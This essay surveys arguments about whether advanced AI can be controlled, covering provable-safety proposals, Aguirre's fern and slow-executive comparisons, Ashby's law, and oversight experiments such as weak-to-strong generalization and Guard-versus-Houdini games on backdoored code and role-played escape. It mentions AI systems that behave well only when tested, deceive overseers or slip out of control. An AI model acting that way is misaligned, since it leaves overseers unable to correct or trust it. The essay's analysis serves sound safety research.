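Software engineers already accept that a strict checker will reject some safe programs. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside a computer's operating system, admits only those it can prove safe. How many safe programs a checker rejects depends on its rules and on the programs. In one of Pérez-Acle's experiments, a crude rule that refused anything capable of the forbidden act approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A strict checker would refuse every frontier AI system today, because nobody has proved that any of them is harmless.

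### Building only systems that stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build systems so that a proof is available from the start, instead of checking finished systems. They accept the theorem but stress that it covers arbitrary programs. If a developer starts with components that provably have some property, and combines them only in ways that preserve it, every resulting system will have the property too. The property they most want to guarantee is that the system halts.

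An ordinary neural network always finishes, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers of simple arithmetic. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, an inspector could in principle try all 2^L inputs and judge every output, so the question of harm is decidable. In practice this is impossible for all but the smallest inputs. An input of 300 bits, or about 40 characters of text, has some 10^90 possible values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

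Melo and colleagues therefore suggest attaching a judge to the network, a program that checks each output as it appears and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless stock response. No output that fails the judge's standard can get through, and nobody needs to predict what the network will produce.

Agents are harder to handle because they run a network repeatedly, each output affects what comes next, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose ending the loop after a set number of steps, or adding a penalty for running time that eventually outweighs any reward for continuing.

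Requiring programs to halt is not quite enough to make harm decidable. For example, a program could take an even number above 2, open the safe if the number is not the sum of two primes, and then stop. It halts on every input, but we would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to know whether it is safe on every input. Melo and colleagues also need to limit the length of the input, as they do in their neural network example.

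A program can also do plenty of harm before it halts. If an agent stops after a thousand steps, its messages have still been sent, and other programs it started can keep running. Melo and colleagues say that halting does not guarantee alignment and only makes it possible, in principle, to check for it. They also concede that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. "Resolve" in their title is therefore too strong, although a system certain to stop is surely easier to control than one that isn't.

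### Yampolskiy's broader case

Roman Yampolskiy goes further than Alfonseca and colleagues, arguing in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. He borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" meaning mathematically proven from stated assumptions and "impossible" meaning "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy aims to show the first, but much of his case is of the second kind.

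An earlier paper, *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), contains one real proof. It is the same as the argument about weaker and stronger chess players, and Yampolskiy acknowledges most of its limits, including that people may still be able to predict outcomes. He concludes that "100% safe AI" is impossible but that people can still work towards safer AI.

His argument about control starts with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that exercise would do them good. With each type of control, a badly worded order becomes less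 likely to make the car do something foolish, but the passenger has less say.

Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety. His example doesn't establish this, because the car that pulls over at the first safe place seems to provide a good deal of both. He reaches the stronger conclusion by adding that people may give malicious or contradictory orders, and that where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". The first point is true of every powerful tool. The second is a judgement about acceptable risk, and I think most people would reject it if they had to choose between a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster and a 50% chance.

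Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that explicit control must fail for at least one order. Suppose a person tells a fully obedient machine, "Disobey me." If the machine obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told. The proof applies equally to a soldier or a dog, because nothing can carry out every order that can be put into words. It gives no reason to think a machine would fail to carry out a consistent order such as "switch yourself off". He rejects literal obedience as an undesirable kind of control, partly because orders can be paradoxical.

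The rest of his case relies on analogies and expert opinion. He quotes a remark that humans control tigers by being smarter rather than stronger, and so might lose control if they were no longer the smartest. He also quotes a "theorem" that nobody can keep all advanced AI under control, because someone could remove the safeguards from a safe system and spread the altered copy. This is a serious practical worry, but it depends on what people would do and is not a mathematical result.

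Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has proved that the control problem can be solved. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who replies that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible. Yampolskiy considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases to later work. He accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses can be fully controlled, so his argument leaves open how much control people could have over the many systems between that program and a self-improving superintelligence.

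### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers cannot prove that a bridge will never fall, but they can make collapse very unlikely and say how unlikely it is. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They propose to get similar assurances for AI systems from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

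For a program that operates the gates of a dam, the world model would describe how rain, rivers and gates affect the water level, and the specification might be that the water never rises above the top of the dam. The verifier would have to show that this holds for every pattern of rainfall the model allows. Nobody would need to predict which gates the program will open on a given day.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide this assurance. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release. A self-driving car that has driven a million miles without an accident may become less safe if other drivers start behaving differently around it. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

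The theorem about harm does not rule out their proposal, because the verifier needs to handle only the system its developers have built and can reject it if no proof is found. The main objection concerns the other two components. Alfonseca and colleagues could write "harm humans" as a single instruction because an impossibility proof can assume that harm has already been defined. If checking is impossible even with a precise definition, a vaguer one won't help. But anyone who wants to build a safe system has to supply the definition. Pérez-Acle likewise warns that the forbidden act in his own proofs is "a specified event, not a model of harm".

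Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. They suggest defining harm separately for each setting, or using several specifications at once, some of which a system might learn from data. A separate definition works well for a dam, but it is much harder to see how one would work for a general-purpose assistant that advises millions of people, since some of the harm would come from what those people did next. A learned specification could contain errors its developers hadn't noticed, which is the problem they were trying to solve.

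A proof also holds only as far as the world model is accurate. In the table above, the program that keeps adding 1 is harmless under ordinary arithmetic. But many computers store whole numbers in 32 bits, so the total rolls over to 0 after about four billion additions, which take a few seconds. The safe then opens even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on safety, and to err on the side of caution where possible. This requirement is very hard to meet for a superintelligence, which might find effects that the model's builders had never thought of.

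Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by requiring something simpler than the absence of harm. Pérez-Acle recommends rules that a program satisfies by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a short record is enough to confirm that it complied. A developer could extend this by requiring a person's approval before each important action. The checker would then need no definition of harm, but that person would have to judge each proposed action.

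## The houseplant comparison

Requiring a person to approve every important action protects people only if that person can understand what the machine proposes to do. Some writers think nobody could understand a superintelligence, and they compare its relationship to people with an owner's relationship to a houseplant. James Lovelock used the comparison to describe how such machines would see us. Anthony Aguirre uses it to argue that we could not direct even a machine that sincerely wanted to obey.

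### Lovelock's plants

Lovelock was an English scientist best known for the Gaia theory, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. He was nearly 100 when he published *Novacene* in 2019, and Nautilus published an adapted extract, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, in 2020. He expected AI systems to evolve into electronic beings thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He called them cyborgs, though they would contain no flesh. He thought they would probably see people as plants, "locked in an extraordinarily slow process of perception and action", and that their scientists might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants.

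Writers usually cite the book's figure of 10,000 for how much faster these beings would think. One of Lovelock's examples gives a similar ratio. He believed he could remember first becoming aware of the world in his second year of life, and he thought a newly built cyborg would reach that point in about an hour; there are about 8,800 hours in a year. In a much more extreme example, he wrote that early cells took about a second to respond to a change in light and that a cyborg might detect one in a femtosecond, "a million million times faster". (The ratio is actually a thousand times larger than that.) But a fast light sensor is not evidence of fast thinking.

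Lovelock expected the machines to keep people alive, at least at first, because the machines would need the living world to stop the Earth from overheating. This is a better reason to preserve forests and ocean plankton than to preserve people, who do much less to cool the planet. He also wrote that we would be no more the masters of these machines than a much-loved pet is of its owner.

### Aguirre's fern

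In an interactive version of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks readers to imagine being a newly created AGI committed to carrying out the will of its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left some detailed notes, and the AGI can ask it one question a week, but the AGI will still have to make many decisions alone. Aguirre concludes that the fern has no meaningful control, however good the AGI's intentions are.

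The weekly question fits Lovelock's ratio well. If a person takes one minute to answer, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster waits about a week of its own time for the reply.

Vinge imagined a prisoner who wanted to escape from captors who thought a million times more slowly. Aguirre argues that control would fail even if the machine wanted to obey. His argument therefore doesn't depend on malice, and people can't dismiss it just because they expect to solve the alignment problem.

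Aguirre's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (2025), a chapter of the same work, contains a second version. He writes that a person in charge of a superintelligence would be like a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws included the rule "do what the fern wants", the two are so different in speed and range of action that the word "control" would not apply. He adds that someone would probably rewrite the bylaw before long.

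### The slow executive

Before he gets to the fern, Aguirre describes a chief executive whose staff all work at 100 times human speed. Chief executives can't follow everything in a large company, but with the right people they can understand the main developments and make the big decisions. Aguirre asks whether they could still do this if their staff worked that fast.

The table shows how much time passes for the staff, assuming they never rest, a working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

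| Speed of the staff | While the executive spends one minute on a question | While the executive works an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times human speed | 50 minutes | 400 hours, or 10 working weeks |
| 100 times | 1 hour 40 minutes | 800 hours, or 20 working weeks |
| 10,000 times | About a week, day and night | 80,000 hours, or 40 working years |

The amount of work isn't the main problem, because executives of very large companies already handle as much by delegating and reading summaries. An executive who makes a decision every five minutes makes 96 in an eight-hour day. In an ordinary company with 100,000 employees, the staff work 800,000 hours that day, or about 8,300 hours for every decision. A company with 1,000 employees working at 100 times human speed does the same amount of work.

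The difference is how far a single project can advance between the executive's checks. Ordinary employees can advance it by only a day, while the fast ones can advance it by 20 weeks, with each decision building on the last. If the first decision was a mistake, the executive finds out only after the fast employees have built on it for 20 weeks.

Aguirre developed the story in *Control Inversion* (2025), where the company runs 50 times faster than its chief executive. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explained in his newsletter *Import AI 435* how the executive would lose control without any rebellion. Each time the executive goes to sleep, several working weeks pass for the company. The staff mean well, but they can't stop work every time they need a signature, so they develop procedures that bypass the executive and let the company run at its own pace. Clark found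 this "quite persuasive".

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre counts control as meaningful only if people can understand a system, change its goals, limit it, overrule it and shut it down. A fern meets none of these conditions. If the staff are loyal, the slow executive meets all of them except understanding, because the executive can still change the company's goals, forbid some kinds of business, reverse a decision or close the company. But an executive who doesn't understand what the company is doing won't know which decision to reverse or when to close it.

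Loyal staff could help by pointing out decisions the executive would want to reverse, but the executive would then depend on their judgement about what to mention. A person who controls a machine through its own reports is in the same position.

Aguirre also makes two arguments that don't assume a loyal machine. One is that people would lose any contest for control with a system that was faster and better at strategy. The other is that commercial and military competition would push developers to weaken whatever controls they had. He leaves open one technical route to control, which is to build formally verified systems and extend their abilities gradually, but he thinks the industry would have to reverse its priorities almost completely to follow it.

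### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Aguirre believes that control theory supports the comparison. He cites a law published in 1956 by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby considered a regulator that tries to keep something steady while disturbances push it around. He used "variety" for the number of different possibilities, whether of disturbances, responses or outcomes. The law is

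outcome variety ≥ disturbance variety / response variety

If a regulator has 10 possible responses to 1,000 possible disturbances, there must be at least 1,000/10 = 100 different outcomes. The regulator would need 1,000 responses to hold the result to a single outcome.

In his proof, Ashby assumed that if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes will differ. A given outcome can therefore arise from at most one disturbance per response, or ten disturbances if the regulator has ten responses. A thousand disturbances must then lead to at least 100 outcomes.

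Aguirre's rough version is that a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways of changing. This is much stronger than what Ashby proved. The air in a room has an enormous number of degrees of freedom, since every molecule moves separately, yet a thermostat with one switch can control its temperature. The thermostat only needs to respond to things that would make the room too hot or too cold.

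*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can measure an environment completely, so a regulator should choose what to measure based on its goal. Likewise, someone in charge of a superintelligence doesn't need to follow all its thoughts, as long as they can tell whether the things they care about are safe.

Ashby's assumption can also fail when one response leads to the same outcome for every disturbance, and engineers often design machines to have such a response. Cutting the power stops a machine regardless of what it was doing, so a switch with two positions can control a machine with billions of parts.

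These examples don't show that a superintelligence would be easy to control. People would want it to do useful work, and if it ran hospitals or power stations, they would care about far more than whether it was on. It could also cause disturbances itself. A disloyal machine might look for disturbances that people couldn't answer, as KataGo's attacker searched for unusual positions that KataGo couldn't handle, though a loyal machine would have no reason to. Ashby's law works best as a warning about disloyal machines, but Aguirre cites it to support a comparison that is supposed to hold even for a loyal one.

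The law also allows a regulator to have help. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company whose managers set routes, rules and bonuses while its drivers deal with the traffic. Together they can respond to many more disturbances than the managers could alone. However, the freedom that lets drivers handle the unexpected also gives them more room to depart from the company's aims, and rules that keep them in line reduce what they can do. By delegating, the managers need fewer responses of their own but depend more on the drivers sharing the company's goals.

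In Aguirre's story, General Motors is the fern's helper. It can deal with drought, frost and greenfly in many ways, so if it were loyal, it could keep the fern in perfect health. Whether this counts as control depends on the definition. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their definition does not require people to control AI systems directly, so people could control what matters to them even if a machine they barely understood did the work.

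The fern would still not be in control, because it can't choose a goal or change one. A healthy houseplant gets light and water because its owner decided to provide them. People can choose and change goals, so their control would depend on whether the machine kept responding when they did.

Another of Chin and colleagues' examples gives Aguirre better support. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year can't keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heating is. But how often it needs to read the temperature depends on how quickly the room can cool, not on how fast its electronics run. Similarly, how fast a machine thinks matters less for control than how fast it could do something people would want to stop.

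### The good regulator theorem

Aguirre also cites a theorem that Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970, which states that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved that a regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system if it keeps the outcome as steady as possible and has no unnecessary complexity. "Model" here means only a rule that links states to responses, so the theorem does not show that people would have to understand a superintelligence to control it. A thermostat, for example, follows such a rule when it turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one, but it contains no theory of how air circulates.

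Chin and colleagues take the theorem to mean that decision-makers should be able to work out an intervention's effects, including later ones. This is sensible advice, especially where an action can set off a feedback loop, and people would struggle to follow it with a superintelligence. But even on this reading, the decision-maker's model needs to include only the features necessary for control. Finney's butterfly, for example, has a poor model of people but can still keep out of their reach.

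Aguirre is more careful about the mathematics than his comparison suggests. He writes that the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", and explains in a footnote that he says "approaches" partly because the formal results are less thorough and less well checked than Gödel's or Turing's. I think this still claims too much for Ashby's law and the good regulator theorem. Both describe what a regulator needs to hold a given quantity steady, but not how many quantities people would have to hold steady to be safe.

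### What people have that a fern lacks

People would start from a much better position with a machine they had built than a fern does with General Motors. A fern has no wishes, language or tools, and it did not design the company. People could tell the machine what they wanted, test it before giving it access to anything important, and retrain it if they disliked the results.

Aguirre partly answers this, because he lets his fern leave notes and answer questions. This in effect gives it wishes and language, and he still thinks its control would be meaningless. He would also say that being the designer is less of an advantage than it sounds, since AI systems are "grown rather than designed": developers train them instead of specifying their behaviour. However, developers do decide what computers a system runs on and what it connects to.

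This matters most for speed. A fern can't slow General Motors down, but the people who run an AI system can give it less computing power or make it wait for approval, and a loyal machine would wait. Aguirre himself proposes capping computing power partly to stop AI systems from operating too quickly, so he evidently thinks people could set the speed ratio in advance.

Aguirre worries that they would choose not to. At 100 times human speed, a machine that waits five minutes for an answer loses more than eight hours of its own time. A company that insists on such pauses will fall behind a rival that doesn't, and a military commander may fear losing a war. The machine's advice will also keep proving good, so each pause will look like a waste. He expects the human role to shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". This is a plausible way to lose control, but people, unlike the fern, would lose it through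 a series of choices that they could make differently.

The physical world would slow a machine down too. In his 2017 essay on the myth of superhuman AI, Kelly used "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Experiments on living cells take days or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. General Motors' fast staff would also have to wait for steel to cool and ships to cross the ocean, which would give a slow executive time to catch up. The executive would not get that time when the work is done entirely on computers, such as writing software or trading on electronic markets.

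Kelly's best-known objection is that intelligence is not a single scale. He compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans on the top rung. Ferns, cockroaches and humans all come from an unbroken line of successful reproduction three billion years long, so in his view they are equally evolved. I don't think this weakens the fern comparison much. People can control a fern without being more evolved, because they act faster and have more options in everything that affects it. A machine could have the same advantages over people even if it were worse at some tasks. People might be able to defend themselves by exploiting those weaknesses, as with the ring-shaped trap against KataGo, but they would have to find them first.

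### Ability, power and coexistence

General Motors is more capable than a fern, but it also owns factories, has money and can sign contracts. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished such power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, from intelligence. People today have far more power than people did thousands of years ago because they have better knowledge and tools, though their brains are much the same.

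In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales follows other researchers in using "power" to mean anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, such as money or control of useful technology. A brilliant machine with no money, equipment or allies would have little power in this sense. Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, and asks whether people would lose theirs as a result.

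The fern comparison takes the machine's power for granted, since the story begins with General Motors already in existence. To explain how a machine would gain that power, Aguirre needs other arguments, such as the one about competition forcing people to delegate. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on LessWrong, instead uses historical analogies to argue that an agent better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination can take control of important resources and institutions. Both arguments could be right, but they concern economics and politics, and the fern comparison provides no evidence for them.

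Others object that unequal species often live side by side. In *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, Brennan-Marquez uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a misaligned AGI would probably cooperate with people or deliberately avoid them. But he draws on systems in which all the parties are powerful, and in the fern comparison one party is not. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* makes the opposite forecast. When a much smarter and better organised agent arrives, it typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, in ways the weaker party can't undo.

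Houseplants also coexist successfully with people. People heat rooms for them and have carried them to every continent, but the plants have no control over this.

### Conitzer's ants

If a superintelligence were perfectly obedient, people would still have to decide what to tell it to do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that this would be hard because the machine would have options that people had never thought of and might be unable to understand. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could conceive, so Conitzer imagines that humans somehow came to serve ants. He writes seven short memoirs by these humans, who do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts.

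In the first memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, jobs that ants can understand. Ants don't understand science, so the humans never develop any, and they don't know what to do when a disease strikes.

Giving the humans more freedom leads to a different problem. In the second memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed vast numbers to kill and release them beside the ant colonies. In many stories about AI, a machine similarly satisfies its instructions in a disastrous way, but people can usually see afterwards what was wrong with the instructions. The ants can't see this because they can't grasp the idea of an anteater farm.

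In the next three memoirs, the humans work under restrictions meant to prevent such disasters. They are free to study in all three, and they learn about infectious disease. In one, they may act only as they did before, so they identify the fungus that is killing the ants but do nothing about it. In another, they may only give information, like the proposed "Scientist AI" that answers questions but takes no actions. They can tell the ants where food is, but they can't explain infection. In the fifth memoir, they may take only actions that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use a fungicide because ants couldn't understand it, and many colonies collapse.

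The last two memoirs remove most of the restrictions. In the sixth, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, which is sacred, and they spread through the galaxy to protect a single planet of ants. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is a fact about what ants would want, since an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant. If the council chose to maximise the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

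This argument is stronger than Aguirre's fern comparison because it doesn't depend on speed. Slowing the humans down or giving the ants a year to consider each proposal would not help the ants understand a fungicide.

The comparison depends on a very large gap in understanding, and Conitzer considers whether the gap might be smaller. Kelly had asked why humans couldn't already be close to the limit of intelligence. Conitzer finds this implausible, given how recently humans appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that people can go on learning through language and culture, perhaps with help from AI. But this requires that nothing important be permanently beyond human understanding, and he isn't confident of that. He points out that physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after developing it. However, grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas,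 which shows that people can at least partly understand a stronger player.

Some of the memoirs are also less bleak than they first appear. The ants in the fifth memoir are better off than they would be without humans. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for a similar arrangement, as long as they admit what they are giving up. If a machine took only actions people could understand, it might never cure some diseases, but people would keep a good deal of control while missing benefits they would never know about.

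He also suspects that many alignment researchers have a weaker machine in mind. An AI system might far outdo people in speed or engineering while understanding the world less well in other respects. Such a system could still kill everyone, perhaps by quickly designing and releasing a dangerous organism, so a machine can need great caution long before the comparison with ants or houseplants fits. Ordinary alignment methods might work on this weaker system.

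### What the comparison can establish

The fern is a good counterexample to the belief that people would control a superintelligence as long as it was loyal, and a single imaginary case is enough to refute that belief.

Aguirre draws a stronger conclusion from the comparison. He writes that no plant has ever controlled a giant corporation, so no person would ever control a superintelligence. This follows only if the gap between people and a superintelligence would be about as wide as the gap between a plant and a giant corporation, which still has to be shown. The conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of species. Lovelock compared people to plants and then, in the next paragraph, to dogs. A dog can influence its owner by asking to go out, refusing food or waking the owner early. Someone who started from dogs would conclude that people might lose overall control of a superintelligence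 but keep a fair amount of influence over their daily lives.

Aguirre's slow executive is a better guide because it starts with something familiar and changes only the speed. We can ask at what speed control breaks down, and which procedures would delay this. An executive could surely manage staff who worked twice as fast, but would have little hope of managing staff who completed a 40-year career in a day, unless the executive could make them wait. Developers could investigate the range in between with real AI systems by varying how much work a system does before a person looks at it.

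Aguirre's aside about rewriting the bylaw raises the possibility that a weak party can depend on strong parties to watch one another. In practice, courts enforce a company's bylaws, and the judges are about as capable as the executives. Similarly, a young child who inherits a fortune can't supervise the trustee who manages it, but a court can, and it can replace a dishonest trustee. With a superintelligence, though, the only parties strong enough to watch it might be other AI systems.

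AI companies already plan something similar, in which each generation of AI helps people to align the next. Aguirre responds with a story in which a first-grader looks after the fern because its fronds are pleasant. The first-grader writes detailed instructions for a second-grader, with a note asking them to follow the instructions. The second-grader does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to a college graduate, a manager, an executive and finally the chief executive of General Motors. Each step might seem to work, but Aguirre thinks the notes would make almost no difference, and the company would do what the fern wants only to the extent that its chief executive, board and shareholders happened to care about children and ferns.

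Small losses would add up over a chain of this length. There are 15 handovers from the first-grader to the chief executive. If each had a 95% chance of passing on the fern's wishes intact, and nobody corrected any mistakes, the wishes would have only about a 46% chance of reaching the chief executive intact (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46).

The story leaves out an important advantage. A child can only write to an older child, who is free to throw the letter away, whereas an AI system that helps train its successor can influence the successor's goals. People could also inspect the result of each stage before starting the next. Researchers have begun to test how well chains of supervision work on real models.

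## Experiments in supervising stronger systems

Aguirre's fern comparison implies that a weak party cannot direct a much stronger one. But AI companies are relying on people and weaker models to supervise each new generation of models. They hope this will work mainly because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take a while, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a laptop can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, even though nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. An overseer could therefore accept the factors from a machine without knowing anything about how it found them.

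Software is often hard to check. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. Tests can show that the program works in a few thousand cases, but the reviewer also needs to know that it does nothing unintended, and a harmful instruction could be on any line. Plans can be just as hard to judge. Some commentators thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, so an overseer who had to approve each move might have vetoed it.

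### Weak-to-strong generalization

Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superintelligence. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak AI model in place of the human overseer. They trained a small model on a task using correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do.

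At worst, the larger model would learn to copy the small one's mistakes. But a model that has learned from a vast amount of text may already be capable of the task, in which case the labels only need to indicate what people want it to do. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score)

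The student is the large model trained on weak labels, and the best possible score is what a copy of that model scores when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the student has gained 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the copy, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. The third task, predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, is the closest to alignment because companies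 use such predictions to train their models to behave well. Results were worst on this task, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues improved some of these results by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method works because the student is usually right when it disagrees with the labels. If a student disagreed because it had different goals, the same reward would presumably strengthen the disagreement.

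Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept and gave two reasons why the results might be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they could learn to reproduce human judgements, including the errors, whereas GPT-4 had no similar practice at imitating small models. Second, GPT-4 had learned from text in which people did such tasks well, but there may be no examples of superhuman work for future models to learn from. The researchers concluded that training on human ratings, the usual method today, would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

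Too much training on weak labels can also reduce the student's accuracy. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student picked up its supervisor's errors. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), found that the main limits are the quality of the weak model and what the training rewards.

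An overseer may be more useful as a critic than as a teacher who supplies the answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model commented on a stronger model's work, and the stronger model revised it. This improved results on tests of reasoning and alignment, provided the comments were good. The critic had to avoid giving misleading advice, but it didn't have to solve the problem or judge the whole answer.

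### Oversight as a contest

The strong model in Burns and colleagues' experiment wasn't working against its supervisor, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied supervision as a contest between a "Guard", which plays the overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. The researchers had many AI models play both roles in four games and used the results to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. They compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model gave the better answer.

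They used these ratings to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher. In an ordinary Elo contest, a player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
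| Backdoor Code | Recognise a program that contains a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

These figures come from fitted curves and assume that the Guard divides the gap into the best number of smaller steps. Debate's figure is far higher than those for the other games, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin.

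Debate is also promising because more capable judges did better at it, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. Engels and colleagues suggest choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from each increase in ability than the system it oversees.

Earlier experiments also found that judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposite answers than when they heard from a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which reviews these experiments, notes that people usually consult only one model. It proposes accepting an answer only after a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If that limit were 50% and the checks were independent,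 a false answer would pass all ten of ten checks less than once in a thousand times. The proposal depends on finding such checks, which is easy when the answer is the factors of a number but hard when it is a long program.

Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might do it better. However, many of the faults hidden in the programs would have been obvious to a person. Acting out an escape in a story is also very different from escaping. The four percentages are therefore poor forecasts of how often real oversight would fail, but they show how much the result depends on the task.

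### Chains of supervision

People might avoid a single large gap by having a trusted model supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues treat each step as a separate contest and multiply together the Guard's chances of winning each one, since every step has to succeed. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more opportunities to fail.

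Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and people want to supervise a system 800 points stronger than their best trusted model. If skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability, Engels and colleagues' formula gives these results:

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that a given step succeeds | Chance that every step succeeds |
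|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

In this example, four steps work best, but supervision still fails two times out of three. Engels and colleagues found that small steps help most when the game favours the Guard. When it favours the Houdini, a single step is usually best, because every extra step is another contest the Guard will probably lose. In all four of their games, the estimated chance of success generally fell as the target system became stronger.

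Burns and colleagues had already tried a real chain of models, in which each model produced labels for the next. The chain helped considerably on chess puzzles and slightly on language tasks, but made no difference to predicting people's preferences.

A chain of supervision has to be very reliable at each step to be reliable overall. If eight generations each supervise the next, and each step independently has a 95% chance of success, the whole chain has about a 66% chance (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). At 99% per step, the chain has about a 92% chance. For the whole chain to have a 99% chance, each step could fail only about once in 800 times. American policy on nuclear reactors aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. For the whole chain to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, each step could fail only about once in 80,000 times.

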